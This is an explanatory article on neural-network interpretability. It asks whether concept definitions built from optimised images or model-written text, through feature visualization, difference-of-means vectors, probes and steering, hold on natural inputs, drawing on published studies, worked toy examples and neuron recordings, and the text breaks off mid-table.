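# Defining a neural network's concepts with generated examples, and whether the definitions hold on natural inputs

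## What it means to define a concept by generated examples

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots. Much of this work assigns meanings to parts of a network. For example, a researcher might find that one number rises when a picture contains fur, or that a certain pattern of numbers accompanies text about fear. To assign such a meaning, a researcher needs examples of the concept. These can be natural, such as photographs, human writing and logs of real conversations, or they can be generated by a machine. A researcher can generate them by computing the image that most activates one part of the network, or by asking a language model for a few hundred short texts on a theme. Generated examples take little effort to produce and come already labelled, and several recent studies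 define their concepts using only these. Researchers disagree about whether such definitions still hold on natural inputs, meaning photographs, human writing and conversations that were not produced for the study.

### Units, activations and concept vectors

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using weights set during training, and outputs a new list. A unit is one entry in such a list. In an image network, it may be a single neuron, tied to one position in the picture, or a channel, which applies the same detector at every position. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an illustrated guide to image networks, mostly uses channels. The number a unit outputs for an input is its activation, and the word also refers to the whole list of numbers at one layer.

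A list of numbers is also a point in space, so the activations of two units give a point on graph paper. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) studies emotion words in Gemma 2 27B, a Google language model. Each layer of this model produces 4,608 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), so its activations are points in a space of 4,608 dimensions, with one axis for each unit. Concepts need not line up with the axes. For example, *Feature Visualization* includes a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Researchers therefore also study directions that combine many units, and a direction that they take to stand for a concept is called a concept vector.

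One widely used recipe for a concept vector is the difference of means. Collect examples of the concept and a comparison set, run both through the network, record the activation h at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (1/n₊) Σ h(x₊) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x₋)

Here x₊ runs over the n₊ examples of the concept and x₋ over the n₋ comparison examples. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share and leaves their differences in v, including any the researcher didn't intend. The vector therefore depends on the comparison set as well as on the examples of the concept. For this reason, *From Stories to Features* (2026), which builds concept vectors in bulk from stories that a model writes, treats a concept and its chosen opposite as a single item. Courage contrasted with cowardice need not give the same vector as courage contrasted with recklessness. Some studies use no opposite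 and instead subtract a grand mean, the average over all the concepts in the set, as Hollowell does for 171 emotions.

The direction v can be used to detect the concept in a new input or to steer the network. Detection uses the dot product h·v, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Steering replaces h with h + αv while the network runs, where α sets the strength. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers both uses, defines them with these same formulas. A direction can also come from a probe, a small classifier with its own list of weights w. Training adjusts w until h·w, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, is near 1 for examples of the concept and near 0 for the rest.

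The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score negatives above positives. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off.

### Two kinds of generated stimulus

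The older way to generate a stimulus is to optimise an input using the network itself. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write the target as x* = arg max f(x), the input x that most activates unit f. The weights stay frozen while a search changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation. The resulting picture is called a feature visualization.

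The newer kind is text or images that a model generates on request. For each of 500 concepts in *AxBench*, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses to ordinary instructions, working the concept into each one. The model under study wrote another 72 responses that didn't mention the concept, which served as negatives. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses the model Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 100 subjects per concept, then puts each into a template to make contrasting pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". It also makes matching pairs of images from descriptions written by the same model, with an editing instruction for each side of the contrast.

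These two kinds of example go wrong in different ways. An optimiser uses the response of the unit under study at every step, so it can find a peculiarity of that unit that no photograph would trigger. A model that writes examples on request has no access to the unit, but its writing habits end up in the examples. *AxBench* gives a measure of this effect. Its difference-of-means vectors detect concepts in held-out generated text with an AUROC of 0.942, and its probes reach 0.940, but a classifier that only counts words and uses nothing from inside the network reaches 0.914. Wu and colleagues say that this classifier exploits statistical biases in model-written text. The positive and negative training examples also have different authors, so a detector could rely partly on authorship instead of the concept.

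### The data manifold and three ways to leave it

At the size many image classifiers take, an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 pixel values. Almost every combination of values gives static. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and they lie close together there, since slightly raising the contrast or brightness of one plausible photograph gives another. The small region where natural inputs lie is called the data manifold.

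Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated how many independent variables are needed to specify a point in the region. In a set with d dimensions, doubling the search radius around an image multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2 to the power d, so they could estimate d from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours. Their estimates for ImageNet ranged from 26 to 43, depending on how many neighbours they used. To check the method, they ran it on pictures of basenji dogs from a generator with only ten free inputs, and got about ten.

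The word "manifold" suggests one smooth sheet, which is probably too simple. Pope and colleagues call the hypothesis controversial and acknowledge that nobody can be sure a real dataset resembles a sample from a manifold. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that estimated dimensions differ between image classes, which fits a collection of separate pieces better than a single surface. The exact shape matters less here than the fact that training examples all come from a small region, and that training has done little to determine how the network behaves outside it.

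People use "off-manifold", "synthetic" and "out of distribution" loosely for several different situations, and arguments about generated stimuli often slide between them.

Generated examples can be unlike anything a camera or writer would produce. An optimiser that can set pixels freely produces noise and fine repeating patterns that strongly activate the unit but don't look like anything recognisable. *Feature Visualization* compares these images to optical illusions for neural networks, and Zhu and Cangelosi place them far outside the manifold of natural images. The equivalent in text would be a string of random tokens.

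Most model-written text consists of *plausible inputs in an unusual mix*. Anyone might write "a chef is happy", but no ordinary collection of human writing contains a hundred sentences on that template, half ending in "happy" and half in "sad". This difference in proportions is a distribution shift, and reading the examples one at a time won't reveal it because each is plausible on its own. Hollowell notes a related limit of using a corpus of stories written by Claude, Anthropic's model, which is that the resulting vectors represent emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction.

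Steering changes a network's activations directly, without changing the input. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, almost surely, no prompt produces the steered activations. There are only countably many prompts, so they can produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space, and a shift by a steering vector v has probability zero of landing exactly on another of those points. The theorem covers random vectors, difference-of-means vectors, and even a vector chosen to force a match at one token, because the match then fails at the next token.

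An exact match is a strict standard, since even a change of one part in a billion would fail it while presumably having no effect. Distance from the natural activations is a more useful measure. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how this distance arises with two units whose natural activations fill a disc of radius r. If the first coordinate comes from a point on the disc's right edge and the second from a point on its top edge, both points are natural, but the combination lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Copying part of an activation from one input to another can produce such a combination. Grant and colleagues also tested three common kinds of intervention on real networks, including a shift along a mean difference. In each case, the altered activations were farther from natural activations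 than natural activations were from one another.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, assume that natural activations at a layer lie near some low-dimensional set, and that the rest of the network handles an activation less reliably the farther it is from that set. This would explain their finding, across several methods, that stronger steering brings more of the concept into the output and makes the output less coherent. Their curves fit the data well, but that is indirect evidence that natural activations lie near such a set.

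These departures can occur separately. Steering a model on a real user's question produces an unnatural activation from a natural input. A model-written story, by contrast, causes a natural activation under Mishra and colleagues' standard, because the story is itself a prompt. The only problem may be the other examples grouped with it in the dataset.

### An optimised input that shows the wrong feature

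Suppose a unit computes x1 + 3·x2 from two features of an image. The first, x1, measures how furry the image is, from −1 to 1. The second, x2, measures a fine pixel pattern that cameras never record, so x2 = 0 in every photograph. On photographs, the unit's activation therefore equals x1, which makes it a fur detector with a maximum activation of 1.

If an optimiser can pick any input of length 1, meaning x1² + x2² = 1, the activation is greatest when the input points the same way as the weights (1, 3). That input is the weights divided by their length, √10, or roughly (0.32, 0.95), and its activation is √10, or about 3.16. This is more than three times the activation any photograph can produce, and nine tenths of it comes from x2. A researcher who names the unit after this picture will name it for the pixel pattern, which never varies in natural images, and will hardly notice the fur.

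A trained network can have a weight of 3 on a feature that never occurs because training leaves that weight unchanged. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight by an amount proportional to the feature it multiplies. Since x2 is 0 in every training image, every update to its weight is 0, and the weight keeps its random initial value. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved a lower bound on the combined effect of such leftover weights. They consider a network with one hidden layer of m units, of which k are active for a given input, and training data that leave ℓ of the d input directions unused. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the output's slope in the unused directions is at least √(kℓ/2md), which is about 0.35 if half the units are active and half the directions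 are unused. Under somewhat stronger conditions, they also show that a small change to the input in the unused directions flips the network's answer.

The theorem assumes that the data lie exactly in a flat subspace and that training adjusts only the first layer. Real photographs don't lie exactly in such a subspace. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images with 3,072 pixel values each, Melamed and colleagues find that 216 directions carry 95% of the variation. The other directions carry the remaining 5%, so their weights do get some training.

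The size of the leftover weight also depends on how the network was initialized and trained. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights during training, make the network less sensitive in the unused directions. In the example, a penalty would shrink the weight of 3, because that weight doesn't affect the unit's activation on photographs. If it shrank to 0.3, the input that activates the unit most would be about (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 1.04, and the visualization would show mostly fur. The example proves that a visualization can mislead badly, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real networks.

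### A perfect detector that falls to chance

Texts that a model writes on request have a different weakness, which appears even on ordinary inputs. Suppose we describe each text by two numbers, (concept, style), where style is a manner of writing unrelated to the concept. If the model uses this style whenever it writes about the concept, and the comparison texts have neither, the positives lie at (1, 1) and the negatives at (0, 0). The difference of means is then (1, 1), which weights style as much as the concept. Positives score 2 and negatives score 0, for an AUROC of 1.

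Suppose that in natural text, people who express the concept write plainly, and the flourishes appear in text that doesn't express it. Natural positives then lie at (1, 0) and natural negatives at (0, 1). Both score 1, so every comparison between a positive and a negative is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

That pairing is a worst case for this vector. If style and concept were unrelated in natural text, so that all four combinations were equally common, the AUROC would be 0.875, a decent score even though the vector has the same fault. If the style difference were twice as large as the concept difference, with generated positives at (1, 2), the vector would be (1, 2). Plain positives at (1, 0) would then score 1 and ornate negatives at (0, 2) would score 4, so the detector would rank every one of these negatives above every positive.

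Testing on fresh examples from the same generator does not help, because they pair concept and style in the same way. *From Stories to Features* reports its AUROC on held-out stories from the pool that supplied the training stories. This guards against a vector that fits only a few particular stories, but not against one that captures style instead of the concept. A trained probe has the same problem, because concept and style are interchangeable in the generated data and nothing in training favors either. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give the example of a probe for French, which could also pick up maleness if French text were disproportionately about men.

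In the example, writing the negatives in the same style as the positives fixes the problem. The negatives then lie at (0, 1), so the style cancels and the vector is (1, 0). Researchers use sentence pairs that differ in a single word for the same purpose. This kind of matching works for the differences that a researcher thinks to match.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reproduced the fault in a real network, with topic instead of style. For ten *AxBench* concepts, a vector made by subtracting the grand mean had a steering score of 0.565 when the examples covered their natural spread of topics. When about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics, the score dropped to 0.306, and the vector pointed largely along the topic direction (cosine 0.849, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Removing the topic component using the true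 topic labels raised the score to 0.583, so that component had caused the drop. The paper's own method, which doesn't use topic labels, scored 0.543.

Carelessly selected real examples can also teach a probe something other than the intended concept. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise correct answers to questions from existing test sets, and varied only which pairs of answers the probes learned from. In one condition, the model gave the correct answer the higher probability; in the other, it gave the correct answer the lower probability. The labels were correct in both conditions, and the test questions were the same. Probes from the first condition beat a baseline that ranks answers by their average log-probability, while probes from the second did worse than the baseline. Yu and colleagues also trained probes on pairs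 of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the target, and these probes still tended to pick out correct answers. The probes had mostly learned which answer the model gave the higher probability, and in ordinary data that answer tends to be correct. When a model generates the examples, though, which features occur together depends on the model's habits and the wording of the prompt, so there is less reason to expect the same combinations in the world.

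### What it can mean that a definition generalises

A definition built from generated examples could carry over to natural inputs in different senses. It might *rank* them correctly, scoring those with the concept above those without it. It might reflect the *computation* the network performs on them. Or it might predict the effect of an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the input or to the activation.

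Ranking is the easiest to check because it requires only labelled natural data and an AUROC. But a vector can rank inputs well even if the network doesn't use it. The word counter in *AxBench*, for example, detects concepts without access to a network. A probe that ranks well can also point in the wrong direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) simulates activations in which a concept moves points along one axis while an unrelated disturbance spreads them along another line. The classifier's weights tilt away from the concept's axis to cancel the disturbance. This tilt helps separate the points, but it makes the weight vector a poor description of how the concept changes the activation.

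The fur detector shows how the three meanings differ. The optimised picture is an accurate guide to interventions, since adding 0.1 to x2 raises the activation by 0.3. It is nearly useless for ranking photographs, because a detector based on x2 gives every photograph the same score. It is also wrong as an account of what the unit computes on photographs. In the style example, the vector fails at ranking, but steering with it raises both the concept and the style.

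Park and colleagues asked when such notions coincide. They treat a concept as something that can change while everything else stays fixed, such as the language of a sentence or the sex of the person in it. They compare three notions of a concept: a direction shared by many word pairs, a quantity that a probe can measure, and a vector that changes the output when added. Under their assumptions, all three agree if angles are measured so that concepts that can vary independently are at right angles to each other. Their construction starts from pairs that differ only in the target concept. The generated texts in the style example don't meet this condition.

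Measurements on real models show that a method can be good at detecting a concept but poor at steering with it, or the reverse. In *AxBench*, the difference of means and the probe score 0.942 and 0.940 at detection, which is not a significant difference. At steering, on a scale from 0 to 2, the difference of means scores 0.239 and the probe 0.098, while asking the model for the concept in a prompt scores 0.894. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a "shift adapter", a small add-on to Gemma-2-2B, for each of the 500 concepts. The adapters score 0.867 at steering, but their AUROC is only 0.571 when used as detectors.

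## The case for generated stimuli: they separate causes from things that merely occur together

Photographs that strongly activate a unit tend to share several features, and the unit may respond to only one of them. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give four examples from one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For one unit, the top photographs suggest that it detects baseballs, while the image optimised to activate it suggests stripes. For the other three, the competing readings are animal faces or snouts, clouds or fluffiness, and buildings or sky. They say that optimising an image, unlike searching a dataset, "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Zhu and Cangelosi repeat the claim in almost the same words eight years later.

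Suppose a unit outputs s, the amount of striping in an image, and ignores b, the presence of a ball. If most of the stripiest photographs in a dataset show baseballs, the photographs that activate the unit most will mostly contain balls, and nobody can tell from them whether s or b drives the unit. An optimiser that generates an image to activate the unit uses derivatives, the rates at which the activation changes with each feature. Here the derivative is 1 for s and 0 for b, so the optimiser adds stripes and nothing pushes it towards adding a ball. The derivatives are computed from the network's weights, so they don't depend on which features appear together in the photographs.

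This is strong as a claim about interventions, because a change that follows the derivatives does raise the activation. But it doesn't establish whether the added feature ever varies in photographs. The fur detector described earlier had a derivative of 3 for a pixel pattern that cameras never record, so an image made by following the derivatives would include that pattern for the same reason it leaves out the ball. Olah and colleagues observe that most notable papers on feature visualization present a way of dealing with such patterns as one of their main points.

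### From the first version to the 2017 recipe

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, started from the obvious alternative, which is to find the examples in a dataset that most activate a unit. They saw two problems with it. A researcher has to decide how many examples to keep and how to combine them, and perhaps only part of each example contributes to the activation, which is hard to see by inspection. So they dropped the restriction to existing examples and searched all images of a fixed length:

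x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation, and ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector of pixel values. Without a limit on length, the search could raise a linear unit's activation indefinitely just by scaling up the image. The search uses gradient ascent. It starts from random pixels and computes the gradient, the list of derivatives of h with respect to each pixel. It then moves the image a small step along the gradient, rescales it to the average length of the examples in the dataset, and repeats until the activation stops rising much.

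Erhan and colleagues searched for images that strongly excite a single unit, using small networks trained on handwritten digits or on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. From nine random starts, most searches for a given unit ended at roughly the same pattern, and that pattern mostly didn't excite other units. On patches 20 pixels wide, the search no longer converged to a single best pattern. They also held one unit on in a network that can generate its own inputs, and sampled images from it. Those samples looked like whole digits, whereas the optimised images looked more like parts of digits. They suggested that the parts may describe the unit more accurately, because many other units contribute to a whole digit. This is close to the argument that generated stimuli can separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely occurs alongside it.

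Other researchers applied the method to larger networks. As *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) recounts, Le and colleagues used it to picture a whole class of object. The pictures were often hard to recognise, so *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added several regularisers, penalties or constraints that favour more natural-looking images. The main problem was fine, repetitive noise. Olah and colleagues trace part of it to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They credit Mahendran and Vedaldi with penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, and Nguyen and colleagues with blurring the image during the search. Both remedies reduce noise but also discourage real edges, which contain fine detail too.

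The recipe in *Feature Visualization* relies on two other remedies. It runs as follows:

1. Choose an objective, such as the activation of a channel across all positions. For an output class, use the class's raw score, because its probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.
2. Start from random noise, storing the image as Fourier coefficients (the strengths of wave patterns from broad to fine) in place of pixel values.
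3. Convert the coefficients to pixels and add a 16-pixel border. Shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels, and crop the border.
4. Run the result through the network and compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the coefficients.
5. Move the coefficients a step along the gradient, then return to step 3 with new random shifts and rotations. Olah and colleagues did this 2,560 times per image.

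Zhu and Cangelosi write the update in one line, where z is the list of coefficients, F⁻¹ turns them into an image, τ is the random transformation and η is the step size:

z ← z + η ∇f(τ(F⁻¹(z)))

They use 1,000 steps and apply the same procedure to a vision transformer, an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The procedure produces red and black spots for the ladybird output unit in all four networks they tested.

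The random shifts and rotations remove patterns that depend on exact alignment. Stripes or fur keep their effect when the image moves by a pixel, but a checkerboard tuned to the network's grid loses its effect, so it doesn't build up over the steps.

The Fourier step represents the image as x = Az, where A turns the Fourier coefficients z into pixels. A gradient step in z changes the pixels by ηAAᵀ∇f, where η is the step size and ∇f is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Ordinary gradient ascent on the pixels would change them by η∇f. Olah and colleagues scale the frequencies so that all have equal energy in natural images, and remove the correlations between colours. AAᵀ then approximates the covariance of natural images, which describes how pixel values vary together. The steps are therefore largest along the broad, smooth patterns in which photographs vary most, and small along fine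 ones.

This brings some of the statistics of photographs back into a method valued for being independent of them. In the fur example, photographs never vary along the pixel pattern x2, so a step built from their full covariance would never move along it, and the visualization would show fur. The Fourier version is cruder because it accounts only for frequency and colour, so an unnatural pattern at an ordinary frequency can still appear. Olah and colleagues aren't sure what the step does in general. In theory it changes the route to a maximum but not where the maxima are. In practice the images keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it only speeds up the optimization. But with every other regulariser turned off, it still seems to reduce the noise.

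The last addition addresses a different problem, which is that a single optimised image may show only one of the things a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues optimise several images at once and add a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For each image a, they compute a matrix Gₐ whose entries are the dot products between the responses of every pair of channels in a layer, a summary of style borrowed from artistic style transfer. The term is the negative of the summed cosine similarities between these matrices:

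C = −Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), over all pairs of different images a and b

For example, one unit's simple visualization has eyes and downward curves, so the unit looks like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some generated images have no eyes and one has upward curves, which suggests that the unit detects fur texture. Natural photographs, used to test this hypothesis, broadly confirm it, and they include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

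Olah and colleagues warn that the diversity term can also add unrelated things, such as eyes, to an image. These may appear because they make the image differ from the others, even if they don't help activate the unit. They describe a similar trade-off for regularisers in general, where stronger ones give images that are more realistic and more connected to real use but may bring back misleading correlations that weaker ones avoid. A generator trained on photographs is among the strongest regularisers. Its images look the most realistic, but their content may come from the generator.

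### Background features in concept vectors learned from photographs

The method's advocates picked the stripes and snouts as illustrations. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) used optimised images for the harder job of finding out what had gone wrong in concept vectors from natural examples. They trained probes on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, for 148 kinds of object, using 50 photographs with each object and 50 without it. The probes were right on 81% of new photographs, where guessing gives 50%.

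They then trained a second probe for each object using no images of the object. For the concept "horse", they collected photographs with no horse that the first probe had wrongly flagged, labelled them as horses, and trained the second probe on them. These second probes were still right 74% of the time when tested on detecting the real object. The two probes' vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for sinks and toilets, two objects that share a room. Much of what the original probes had learned was evidently the scene around the object.

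To see what that was, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used the method above, with random rotations, scaling and cropping, to optimise images so that the network's activation pointed as closely as possible along each vector. The images for boats contained water, those for cars contained road, and those for horses contained grass or hay, along with exaggerated features of the objects themselves. The researchers also used outlines of the objects to train vectors that respond at the positions an object occupies, and these produced images with less background. When they subtracted from the car vector the part it shared with its deliberately wrong counterpart, the road and vegetation became much fainter.

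A separate test supports this reading of the pictures. The researchers replaced the background of each test photograph with a random image that didn't contain the object. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, barely better than guessing, while that of the vectors trained on outlines fell only from 63% to 59%. So the vectors whose optimised images showed more background did depend on it more. Difference-of-means vectors had the same fault, falling from 80% to 54%, and their optimised images were usually indistinguishable from those of the probes.

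Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found the top-ranked photographs less effective than optimised images for spotting the problem. Nearly every photograph of a boat contains water, whether or not the vector responds to it, whereas an optimised image contains water only if water raises the vector's score. The difference is one of degree, because the top photographs for the car vector also contained roads and buildings, which might have made an attentive reader suspicious. The researchers judged the optimised images by eye and did not measure how often people would reach the right conclusion from them. They also acknowledge earlier evidence that such images help people little more than natural ones do. The optimised images did not reveal one background feature: vectors for buildings often relied on the upper corners of a photograph, possibly to detect sky. The researchers found this by mapping which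 parts of real photographs contributed to the score.

### The same argument for text written on request

Researchers can replace the background of a photograph to show a horse on a beach, a plausible combination that may be rare in a dataset. They can fill similar gaps in text by prompting a language model. *Feature Visualization* makes the more general point that optimisation lets researchers ask how an example would have to change to activate an additional neuron, which a fixed dataset may not be able to show.

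Some concepts are also too rare to collect. If a chatbot shows some behaviour in one conversation out of 100,000, a researcher who wants 100 natural examples would have to read about ten million conversations. If nobody has yet recorded the behaviour, such as a new form of deception, there are no natural examples to find. A language model can write 100 examples of either behaviour in one batch.

The stronger argument for generated texts is that they let a researcher control what else varies with the concept. Suppose 80% of the natural texts that express fear are about hospitals, compared with 20% of the texts that don't. The difference of means between these two groups will partly detect hospitals, just as the vector in the earlier example partly detected style. If a researcher instead generates a frightened and a calm text on each of a hundred topics, both sides have the same share of hospital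 texts, so the hospital component cancels. The topic experiment on *AxBench* concepts described earlier suggests that controlling for topic matters in practice.

Matched texts are only partly like optimised images. A gradient covers every pixel at once, so it can expose a cause that no one had thought of, as it did with the water around boats. Matched texts control only for the differences that a researcher thinks to match. But a person could have written them, while unconstrained optimisation doesn't guarantee realistic images.

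### Tests on living neurons

Three experiments published in 2019 tested whether optimised images also excite real neurons, even though nobody can compute gradients through a brain.

*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) did not use gradients. The researchers recorded from six macaques' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system where many neurons prefer faces or objects. A generator network trained on more than a million photographs turned lists of 4,096 numbers into images. Each experiment began with 40 grey textures, shown for a tenth of a second each, and the researchers scored every image by how much the neuron fired. Each new generation kept the ten highest-scoring lists and added 30 made by recombining and mutating the old ones. Experiments ran for up to 250 generations.

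As a check, they first ran the procedure on an artificial network, where the evolved images often produced stronger responses than any of more than 1.4 million photographs. In the monkeys, the evolved images became significantly more effective in nearly all of the 46 experiments. The strongest response to an evolved image was significantly higher than the strongest response to a natural one in 24 experiments and significantly lower in one. The other 21 showed no clear difference. The comparison used at most 2,550 natural images, so a larger search might have found photographs that produced stronger responses.

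At one site, photographs did slightly better than the evolved image, and the best ones showed a member of the animal-care staff in a mask and gown, whom the monkey saw every day. Ponce and colleagues argue that the evolved image was still useful because it showed which features of the person mattered, "stripped of incidental information". Olah and colleagues make the same argument about artificial neural networks.

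A response above the natural maximum is weak evidence by itself, as the fur example showed. It matters more whether the synthetic image predicts responses to natural ones, which Ponce and colleagues tested. After evolving an image for a neuron, they searched a large collection of photographs for the ten most similar to the final image, ten of middling similarity and the ten least similar, measuring similarity by the activations of an artificial network. They then recorded the same neuron's responses to all 30. Responses were highest for the most similar photographs and fell as similarity decreased, by a median of 6 to 21 spikes per second per group depending on the monkey. They also evolved images for neurons in the primary visual cortex and measured those neurons' preferred line orientations separately with striped patterns. The orientations in the evolved images correlated with those measurements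 at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, showed 5,000 natural images to five mice, recorded more than 2,000 neurons in each animal's primary visual cortex, and trained an artificial network to predict the responses. For each of 150 neurons per mouse, they used gradient ascent on the network to generate the image predicted to excite that neuron most. Over the following days, they showed the mice these images and recorded the same neurons. The network had been trained only on natural images, so its predictions might have failed for synthetic ones, but they held fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.68 between predicted and actual responses.

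The optimised images contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. According to the textbook account, these neurons respond most strongly to Gabor patterns, small patches of parallel stripes. In one mouse, 131 of the 150 neurons responded more to the optimised image than to the best Gabor pattern. The difference was significant for 93 of them, while only 2 neurons responded significantly more to the Gabor pattern. Researchers choosing stimuli by hand, with the textbook account in mind, could easily have missed this.

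The margin was smaller against natural images. Walker and colleagues searched 5,000 new photographs for the best patch for each neuron, matched in size, position and contrast to the optimised image. The optimised image produced a stronger response in 114 of the 150 neurons. The difference was significant for 52 of them, while the natural patch was significantly better for 11 neurons. The best natural patches also closely resembled the optimised images, so for these neurons the optimisation had mostly found an intensified form of something that occurs in photographs. But the network predicted that only 0.04% of the photographs, or about two in 5,000, would produce more than three quarters of the response to the optimised image.

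The third experiment, by Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, used the same general design in three macaques, recording from area V4, a middle stage of the visual system. A review, *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, describes the usual outcome of such studies as a match between predicted and actual firing. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, reanalysed the V4 recordings. Their networks predicted 85% of the recorded sites well (a correlation above 0.6) when the images were rendered objects on photographic backgrounds, but 38% when the images were optimised ones, which were abstract patterns with no nameable objects. For the optimised images, 40% of sites had a correlation below 0.4. When they instead fitted a model to the responses to synthetic images, it predicted responses to other synthetic images better but almost none of the responses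 to naturalistic ones.

This result is about models of neurons, so it doesn't contradict the finding that synthetic images can drive the neurons themselves. But it affects what a researcher can conclude from the responses, because a description fitted only to optimised images can be accurate for those images and still fail on ordinary scenes, even when both sets of responses come from the same brain area. Ponce and colleagues got useful predictions for photographs, but their images came from a generator trained on photographs, and they predicted the ordering of three groups, which is easier than predicting the response to each image.

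More recent work has looked at what a single best image leaves out. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) reports sets of varied images that keep a neuron highly active. Natural patches that were closer to the neuron's best image, pixel by pixel, drove it substantially less than these varied images did, so pixel similarity to the best image is a poor guide to the response. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* optimised images for the lowest as well as the highest activity in V4, and screened 1.2 million photographs for both. The low-activity images also shared recognisable features, which an image optimised only for the highest activity could not have revealed.

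## The case for natural inputs: a maximum says little about ordinary behaviour

Photographs usually activate a unit much less than its feature visualization does, so a researcher who uses the visualization to learn how a network handles photographs has to infer the unit's ordinary behaviour from an extreme case. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved that this inference is not guaranteed to hold in general. Their theorems and a series of experiments with human participants are the main support for the view that natural inputs should define what a unit stands for.

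### Two units with the same visualization

Geirhos and colleagues scale every pixel value and every activation to lie between 0 and 1, so a unit is a function f from images to numbers in that range. They idealise feature visualization in its favour, by assuming that the optimiser always finds the true extremes and returns four items:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

Here x_max is the image with the highest activation, f_max, and x_min is the image with the lowest, f_min. A decoder D is any rule that uses these four items to predict the unit's activation for every possible image. It represents the researcher who looks at the pictures. Its error, ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞, is the largest gap between predicted and actual activation over all images.

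Proposition 1 is that some decoder satisfies the following for every f:

‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

This decoder predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max for every image. Its error is never more than half the range, even though it doesn't use the pictures.

By Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee anything better. Take any decoder D and any unit f from one of several broad classes, such as the class of all neural networks. The same class contains another unit f′ with exactly the same visualization, Φ(f′) = Φ(f), for which

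‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

Theorem 2 concerns the easier task of deciding whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Unless f is constant, there is again an f′ with the same visualization and an image for which the decoder gives the wrong answer.

The proofs use pairs of very simple functions. Suppose images differ in only one respect, x, which runs from 0 for a blank image to 1 for a complete dog's head. Consider two units:

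f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x)

f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs to 1, while f₂ climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both have an activation of 0 for the blank image and 1 for the dog's head, so an optimiser can return the same two pictures for both. For an image halfway between, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 1. A decoder receives the same four items in both cases and must make the same prediction p, so its errors are p and 1 − p, and one of these is at least 0.5. The same image proves Theorem 2, because the correct answer is "closer to the minimum" for f₁ and "closer to the maximum" for f₂. The flat stretches create ties (f₂ is already at its maximum at x = 0.5), but tilting them slightly removes these and keeps nearly all of the gap.

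### What a researcher would need to know already

Knowing something about the unit in advance can rule out some of the rivals f′. Geirhos and colleagues worked through a list of such assumptions, with these results:

| What the researcher knows about the unit | Can a visualization predict its activations, even approximately? | Can it show whether an activation is closer to the maximum or minimum? |
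|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that minimises average error on some data | No | No |
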